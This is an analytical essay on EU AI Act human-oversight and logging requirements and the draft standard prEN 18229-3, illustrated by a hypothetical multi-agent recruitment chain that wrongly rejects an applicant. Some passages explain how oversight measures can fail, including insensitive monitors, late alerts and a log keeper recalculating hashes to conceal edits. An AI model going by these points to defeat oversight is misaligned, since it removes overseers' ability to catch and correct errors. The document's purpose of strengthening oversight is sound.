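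Remy Wehrung replied that the first question is why anyone gave the agent those three permissions together. On this view, whoever designs or uses an agent must justify the authority they delegate, and records of its actions cannot replace that justification. Wehrung also warned that supervising every step could turn into permanent suspicion and destroy much of an agent's usefulness. Banks, for example, do not review every employee's keystrokes. If the supervising software is a black box, companies would also be proving compliance with a tool they cannot check.

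Henri Sirkkavaara defended the post. He argued that without records of what the agent did, nobody outside the company can test its claim that the permissions were sensible. A malicious input can also redirect an agent whose permissions looked reasonable. Sirkkavaara used the banking comparison to support his own view, since banks score every transaction automatically and send only a small share to a person. He has a stake in the debate because he promotes Vaara, an open-source program for producing this kind of evidence that appears to be his own. By mid-May the two largely agreed that design decisions and runtime records support each other, although Sirkkavaara still held that the design decisions can't be checked without the records.

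The post overstates what the law requires. Article 14 does not mention evidence for each action, and Article 12 requires records of events relevant to its three purposes. The post also says that Article 14 obliges deployers, when it binds providers. The theft in the post's own example shows only in the sequence of actions, which counts against judging actions one at a time. A log would reveal the theft only if it linked the entries for reading, exporting and deleting.

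The post recommends hash-chained logs to expose tampering. Each new hash covers the current record and the previous hash:

*hₙ* = H(*rₙ*, *hₙ₋₁*)

Here *rₙ* is the current record and H is the function that calculates the hash. If someone later changes the score of 61 to 75, that record's hash and all the hashes after it no longer match. The post presents this as a way to detect tampering without a trusted third party, but a provider that controls the entire log could change the score and recalculate every later hash. To prevent this, the provider would have to deposit the latest hash with someone else, perhaps the employer, at the end of each run. If the extraction agent's error was in the log from the start, the hashes would still match.

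Reviewing permissions and keeping records help find different problems in the recruitment chain. The employer can judge before the first run whether the orchestrator should be allowed to send CVs to an unknown agent, while a log would only show afterwards that it had done so. But the scoring agent is only permitted to give scores, and reviewing that permission would never have revealed what happened to applicant 217. Since logging every handoff costs this provider so little, it has no good reason to wait until the law is clear on whether it must.

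## The draft European standard on human oversight

The draft standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a companion to the logging standard. Once finished, it should give providers a recognised way to meet Article 14. The seller of the recruitment chain most needs to know whether oversight by a recruiter who can only reject names from the shortlist will meet the standard. If not, the seller may also have to show how the recruiter would find out that the extraction agent had misread a date.

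### How oversight got its own document

JTC 21's working group 4, on "foundational and societal aspects", wrote the earlier joint draft on logging, transparency and oversight as Part 1 of a framework on trustworthy AI. An older list from Portail Qualité gives accuracy and robustness as Part 2. According to the European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), experts could object to the editor's answers to their comments on the joint draft until 4 January 2026, and the group went through the objections on 7 and 9 January before sending the text to the European Commission.

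The joint draft was split in stages. By 11 March, CEN-CENELEC had a separate Part 3 on transparency and human oversight. Transparency later became Part 2, and the German listing for CEN-CENELEC's project on only human oversight gives the project's start date as 29 May.

The split allows the logging standard to go ahead even if the national standards bodies reject the text on oversight. CEN and CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft from May, still lists the old joint Part 1 among the documents its users need, but since the split, Part 1 has been a standard on logging.

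CEN-CENELEC's draft of the new Part 3 went to public enquiry in the summer. It came out in Britain on 30 July, and the German enquiry ran from 7 August to 7 October. National standards bodies normally have twelve weeks to vote, so voting probably ended in late October. CEN-CENELEC had not announced a result by early December.

### The clauses and the recruitment chain

DIN, the German standards body, sells the draft from €105.20 and publishes CEN-CENELEC's table of contents for free. The contents list gives only titles, not requirements, so the right-hand column below lists the questions each clause would have to answer for the recruitment chain. The draft may answer them in any way or not at all.

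| Clause | Published title | What it would have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1 | Identification of risk scenarios | Whether the provider must look for errors that begin at a handoff, or only for faults in the shortlist |
| 5.2.2 | Reaction timeframe | Whether the recruiter's time runs out when the chain finishes or when the employer sends rejections |
| 5.2.3 | Selection and documentation of measures | Whether the provider must explain why no person checks a particular handoff |
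| 5.2.4 | Technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention | Whether a chain that produces 80 outputs a minute qualifies, and what the provider must do instead |
| 5.2.5 | Overload and conflict | What happens to flagged files that the recruiter has no time to read |
| 5.2.6 | Review of oversight assignments | Whether a new model behind the scoring agent calls for a fresh look at who oversees it |
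| 5.3.2 | Retrospective review measures | Whether the review must include rejected applicants and finish before the interviews |
| 5.3.3 | Alert-triggered intervention measures | How many flawed files the monitor may miss |
| 5.3.4 | Continuous monitoring measures | Whether watching totals is enough when nobody can follow single outputs |
| 5.4 | Specification of deployer-implemented oversight measures | How much checking the provider may leave to the employer |
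| 5.5.2 | Testing for automation bias | Who takes the test, where the errors are, and what result is good enough |
| 5.6.1 | Output interpretation support for designated persons | Whether a score of 61 is an output that the recruiter must be able to interpret |
| 5.7 | Functional requirements for designated person intervention functions | Whether the recruiter must be able to act on the 390 rejections as well as the ten selections |

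The draft's term for the overseer is "designated person". Some of these questions have fairly obvious answers. For example, a provider that identifies risks carefully would be unlikely to ignore extraction errors, whatever clause 5.2.1 requires. The answers to others could determine whether the chain needs a different design.

### Time to react and too many alerts

Clause 5.2.4 is probably the most important one for agent chains. Its title suggests that the committee considered systems in which no person can intervene in real time. But the title doesn't show how the clause treats them. It could require the provider to redesign such a system, or allow the provider to sell it with other safeguards.

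A lot also depends on what "real time" means. The EU's data protection supervisor, EDPS (2025), considers real-time oversight potentially the most consequential kind, because the operator can still review the system's behaviour and intervene before the output takes effect. By that reasoning, the operator of the recruitment chain has plenty of time to intervene, because no applicant is affected until the employer sends invitations and rejections days later. If the clause instead applied to each handoff, almost every chain of agents would need the exception.

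The word "technical" also narrows the clause. A lock between scoring and ranking is easy to build, and its only drawback is the hours somebody must spend reviewing the scores. The payment chain sends money that nobody can recall, but its software could hold a transfer overnight. Intervention is technically infeasible in far fewer cases, such as a program that must block a cyberattack within milliseconds. If the clause accepted speed or cost as a reason, it would excuse the chains that companies buy to save time, and providers could qualify by making their products faster.

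The reaction timeframe in clause 5.2.2 has to be long enough for the work involved. In the earlier example, the monitor flagged 43 files, which take about three and a half hours to read. If the employer's software sends rejections one hour after the ranking, the recruiter can read only 12 files before then, leaving 31 unread. A provider could truthfully document that every alert arrived an hour before any rejection went out, although most came too late to be useful.

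Clause 5.2.5, on overload, would have to specify what happens to the 31 unread files. Holding them protects the applicants but delays filling the vacancy, while releasing them makes the alerts pointless. The "conflict" in the clause's title is harder to interpret, as it could mean two recruiters giving opposite instructions or two alerts calling for different actions.

### Review, alerts and monitoring

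The three categories in clause 5.3 correspond to retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. No title mentions approval gates or limits that a person sets before the agents start. The draft may cover them under another heading, and a provider that relied mainly on approval gates would want to check before following the standard.

The draft has about two pages on retrospective review, roughly twice as much as on either of the other categories. This suggests that the committee takes later review seriously, which helps with chains that no one can follow step by step. A useful clause would distinguish reviews that can still change a result from those that only improve the next run.

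A provider can meet almost any requirement to have alerts by choosing an insensitive monitor. If a clause required only a working alarm, a monitor that finds 20% of flawed files would meet it just as well as one that finds 80%. The clause on continuous monitoring would have to specify whether the provider must tell a recruiter with a single vacancy what share of checks usually fail.

### Checks that the provider leaves to the employer

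Clause 5.4 covers oversight measures that the deployer carries out. It has three parts: the conditions for such measures and their documentation, "limitations on residual risk", and notifications that the deployer implements. The second part could considerably affect the recruitment provider's costs.

Suppose the provider knows that the scoring agent undervalues part-time experience but, instead of fixing it, instructs employers to reread 20 of the 390 rejected applications. If the fault has kept five good applicants off the shortlist, a random sample of 20 has only about a 23% chance of including any of them, so the instruction costs the provider nothing but leaves most of the risk in place.

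A serious limit on residual risk would stop the provider from counting this as a solution. But the title doesn't show whether the limit applies to the amount of risk left to the employer, the kind of risk, or only how the provider describes it. According to CEN and CENELEC, the risk management draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk "but does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Employers often handle applications in their own HR software, so the provider may ask them to connect the chain's alerts to it. If an employer never does, the monitor will flag files, but no recruiter will be notified. The clause would have to specify whether the chain may run before the employer has shown that alerts arrive.

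### Testing people and correcting results

The draft has separate clauses on awareness of automation bias and testing for it. This is welcome, because a recruiter can know about the bias and still accept a plausible summary. Both clauses and the start of the next one fall on a single page, so there is room to require a test but hardly to describe a full procedure, unless the clause refers to another document. Providers will probably still have to decide which errors to plant and what pass mark to set.

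A test for automation bias is also narrower than a test of oversight. A recruiter might examine all ten summaries skeptically and still miss applicant 217, because none of them is about that applicant. That recruiter shows no automation bias and could pass the test, which would give the provider good evidence about the recruiter's attitude but very little about whether anyone can detect the chain's errors. To be useful for chains, the test would have to include errors that remove applicants from the list.

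Clause 5.7 has separate parts for "disregard", "override" and "reverse". The recruiter can disregard the output by throwing away the whole shortlist, but this helps applicant 217 only if the next run reads the date correctly. Overriding it would mean moving the applicant from sixtieth place onto the list. Reversing it could mean withdrawing a rejection that the employer has already sent, which works only while the job is open. Article 14 joins the three words with "or", and the standard would have to specify whether a provider may pick the easiest.

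The last part of the clause covers "safe state transition", or what should happen when someone stops the system. For the recruitment chain, a safe state would presumably mean that no rejection goes out, every sub-agent has stopped, and the records survive. The provider can't reach that state alone if another company's checking agent is in the middle of a query. The clause would have to specify whether a chain counts as stopped while an outside agent is still working on an applicant's record.

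Clause 5.8 covers remote biometric identification, so it doesn't apply to recruitment. One of its five parts is on the "technical prevention of unreviewed identification outputs", and others cover the reviewers' interface, independence and competence. No title elsewhere in the draft refers to technically preventing unreviewed results.

### Whether the standard should mention agents

None of the titles mentions agents, delegation or several AI systems working together, though the text under them may. Leaving agents out would be reasonable, because CEN-CENELEC presents the draft as a document for AI systems in general and "not specific to any particular sector", and the Act itself covers agents without naming them.

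Standards are also slow to write and revise. Legal 500's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) gives an average of about six years for a European standard, which the Commission wants to cut to four. Clauses written for an orchestrator and four sub-agents might soon describe an outdated design. Once a standard defines a multi-agent system, some provider will argue that the definition doesn't cover its product because it is only a workflow that uses several models.

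Supporters of general wording can also argue that the existing titles already cover the problem. If the provider has to identify risk scenarios, those include a misread date that lowers a score. The provider also could not ignore what happens between systems, because the risk management draft repeats the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes interaction with other AI systems.

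The argument for specific provisions is that a provider could apply every clause to the shortlist alone and believe it had complied. It would set a reaction time for the shortlist, test recruiters on it and let them override it. Another provider might apply the same clauses to every handoff between agents. Both would claim to follow the same standard, and customers could not tell how each had applied it.

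The biometric clause shows that the committee can write detailed rules for one type of system within a general standard. It is a limited precedent for agents, because Article 14(5) has a special rule for biometric identification but none for agents. Still, a committee doesn't need a special rule to explain how a general one applies. The international logging draft, for example, mentions decision handoffs even though it isn't a standard on agents.

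A general clause that describes the problem rather than the technology is probably the better answer. It could apply whenever an intermediate result can change the outcome for a person and the final output would not show that the result was wrong. The provider would then have to show how the overseer would learn of the error. The clause would cover the recruitment chain and an ordinary program with several hidden stages, but not a program whose results someone can fully verify at the end. It would not supply the evidence that Nannini and colleagues find missing.

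### From the Commission's request to a legal presumption

Even a perfect clause gives a provider no legal protection until the standard completes a fairly long procedure:

1. The European Commission requests the standard. Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe* (2025) dates the request for the AI Act to May 2023, and the Commission has since amended it.
2. The committee writes a draft, and a consultant assesses it. According to CENELEC's *Drafting homegrown European Standards for citation in the Official Journal*, the working group must deal with the consultant's comments before the enquiry.
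3. The 34 national members of CEN and CENELEC, some from outside the EU, such as Britain and Türkiye, collect comments and vote.
4. The committee answers the comments and prepares the final text. Longterm Wiki summarises an October 2025 decision that lets a draft with a positive enquiry vote skip the separate final vote.
5. The Commission cites the published standard in the Official Journal. As the European Ombudsman points out, it must first verify that the standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover.

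The consultant and the Commission both look for gaps between the standard and the law. If the standard ignored rejected applicants, either could catch the omission, provided it considered a system in which rejections matter.

Annex ZA of CEN-CENELEC's oversight draft is about one page long and has a table that matches the standard to parts of the Act. The annex is labelled "informative", but a provider should probably read it first, because it identifies the legal requirements that the standard aims to cover. CENELEC's rules exclude from the annex any requirement that has no link to EU legislation. The committee could add a clause on recruiters' working hours, for example, but following it would not give a provider a presumption of conformity unless the clause corresponded to something in the Act.

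If the standard does not mention agents, the annex could also determine who benefits from the omission. If its table matches clause 5.7 with the override requirement in Article 14(4)(d) without qualification, a provider whose recruiter can reject ten names might claim the presumption, and an authority would have to prove that ten names are not enough. If the annex instead limited the match to outputs shown to the designated person, the provider would have to rely on the text of the Act to defend the other 390 results.

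The standard would not change Article 14 in either case. CEN-CENELEC's 2025 draft on quality management defines an essential requirement as the results to be attained or the hazards to be dealt with, "without specifying the technical solutions for doing so". Parliament and the Council set the result, here effective human oversight. The committee describes one way to achieve it, and a provider may choose another. If the standard accepted a chain in which nobody could restore a rejected applicant, the Act would still require a person to be able to override the output, and an authority or court could say so.

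The standard also cannot bind providers to more than the law requires. *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, an opinion article in Social Europe, argues, in discussing AI in machinery, that standards cannot create protections that legislation does not guarantee. A clause that required a person to read all 1,600 intermediate outputs would go beyond Article 14, and a provider could ignore the clause and comply with the Article in another way.

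### The first standard to finish

One AI Act standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the full process. When its enquiry closed at the end of January 2026, it did not have enough support, either by the number of countries in favour or by their population. ETUC counted 1,288 comments, which the committee arranged to discuss at a five-day meeting in London in March. The standard was later approved, and Arthur Cox reports that the Commission cited it through Implementing Decision 2026/2274.

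That citation gives a presumption of conformity only with Article 17, which requires the provider to have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. The enquiry draft had clauses on suppliers, changes to AI systems, monitoring after sale and serious incidents, all of which matter to a provider that buys a checking agent from a supplier. But a company can have excellent procedures and still sell a chain that shows the recruiter too little.

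CEN and CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) mentions that EN 18286 also addresses measures on human oversight. This could mislead a buyer of the recruitment chain into thinking that a seller who follows the standard has solved the oversight problem. The buyer should ask what the seller's procedures found when real recruiters used the chain. The enquiry draft treats testing under real-world conditions as one way to verify measures against risks to fundamental rights, so the results of a test with planted errors would fit well among the seller's records.

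The Commission cited EN 18286 about ten months after its enquiry ended. If the oversight draft, prEN 18229-3, moves at roughly the same pace, the Commission would cite it in about August 2027, roughly three months before the rules apply to recruitment. CEN and CENELEC (2025) aimed to have the AI Act standards available by the fourth quarter of 2026, and their technical boards requested a small drafting group to speed up six of the most delayed texts. The oversight draft will almost certainly miss that target.

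Waiting is risky for providers. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that the postponed dates are fixed regardless of when standards appear. A provider that began redesigning its chain only after the citation would have three months to build the new controls and test them with recruiters.

### Who can follow and influence the work

Sellers of recruitment chains would like the standard to let them leave as much checking as possible to their customers, while employers and applicants would prefer the seller to fix the product. People outside the committee have little chance of finding out how it weighs these interests, because all the committee's current projects are subject to confidentiality requirements, according to ETUC.

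Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman in 2025 about the development of EU standards for AI. The International Ombudsman Institute's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* summarises the complaint. The standards bodies don't have to disclose who works on the standards and don't publish minutes of their meetings, and the group argued that the Commission had failed to ensure balanced representation of interests.

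The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In a letter of 13 May 2026 (European Ombudsman, 2026), she thanked the Commission for a detailed reply that clarified how it monitors the work, but wrote that important issues remained. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability in the adoption of harmonised standards* (European Ombudsman, 2026) records her decision of 25 November, which found no maladministration. Two days later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026) announced that she had nevertheless asked the Commission for more transparency in the standards organisations' work.

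One argument for confidential drafting is that experts who work for competing companies may be more willing to compromise if nobody publishes their first position. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), any stakeholder in a member country can still comment during the enquiry without belonging to the national standards body. The website StandICT.eu also publicly lists three experts for CEN-CENELEC's oversight draft.

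But the chance to comment is less useful than it sounds. The British page for CEN-CENELEC's oversight draft shows four comments, though that count excludes comments from other countries and perhaps those sent by email. To comment usefully, a person needs time to read a technical document and compare it with the Act, and may have to pay for a copy. A nurse rejected for a job is unlikely to do this, though companies that sell recruitment software have good reason to.

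Trade unions could speak for applicants and recruiters, but they have limited influence too. In testimony included in slides from a January 2026 event held by CEN and CENELEC (2026), ETUC describes its right to give an opinion as "nice to have" but with "limited teeth". The national bodies hold the votes, and ETUC does not have an expert for each of the 34.

Publishing minutes would let the unions see, for example, whether the committee had considered a stricter limit on residual risk in clause 5.4 and why it had decided against one, though it would not give them a vote. The Commission could use the same information when it checks the final standard. The transparency request is therefore well founded, even without any sign that the committee acted improperly.

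The Commission has also proposed a wider reform of the standardisation process. Its draft Standardisation Regulation of 6 October 2026 would set clearer deadlines, increase transparency, and make certain standards referenced in EU law free to read. Parliament and Council still have to consider the proposal, so it will probably come too late for the first version of the oversight standard.

### Guidance available in the meantime

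Two other documents can help a provider before the European standard is ready, though neither gives a presumption of conformity. One is ISO/IEC 42105, which offers international guidance rather than requirements, so a provider cannot prove compliance with Article 14 by citing it. Nannini and colleagues noted that it does not specifically address compound systems of agents. According to DIN's *Information technology* (2025), the project started in August 2023 and the German enquiry on the draft ran until 16 February 2026.

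Providers should be equally careful with ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on managing AI within an organisation. ETUC explains that Europe's standards bodies considered adopting it but do not intend it to be a harmonised standard under the AI Act. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate may reassure customers, but it does not show whether a recruiter can find a misread date.

The other document is a guide to Article 14 from Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025). It is not binding and predates the 2026 amendments, after which the agency planned to update it. The guide goes through the article paragraph by paragraph and illustrates the measures with two invented systems, one that grants social aid and one that controls an insulin pump.

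Several recommendations in AESIA's guide would improve the recruitment chain. To counter automation bias, AESIA suggests a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately makes mistakes to test its users' judgment. The provider could build this mode into the product so that employers would not have to prepare their own planted errors. The guide also recommends checking what people have learned from their training, and it follows the principle that the less a person can oversee a system, the more demanding its verification and governance need to be.

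AESIA states that the deployer must implement the oversight measures that the provider supplies. This supports Wojdyło's view that employers may not leave a high-risk system unsupervised, and it matters to employers in Spain because AESIA is a supervisory agency.

Other parts of the guide are too general for a chain of agents. One condition for effective oversight is that a person be present "at some point in the process", and a recruiter who reads ten summaries already meets it. The guide's two examples are also simpler than a chain, because an aid official or a doctor can usually look at the case itself.

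The aid example does contain an idea that works well for chains. AESIA wants the system to tell families why it denied their application and under what conditions it would have approved it. If the recruitment chain did the same, applicant 217 might learn that three more years of experience would have been enough for an interview. A nurse with 16 years' experience would immediately know something was wrong. The recruiter would have to compare hundreds of records with CVs to find the error, while the applicant already knows the right date and has a strong reason to report it.
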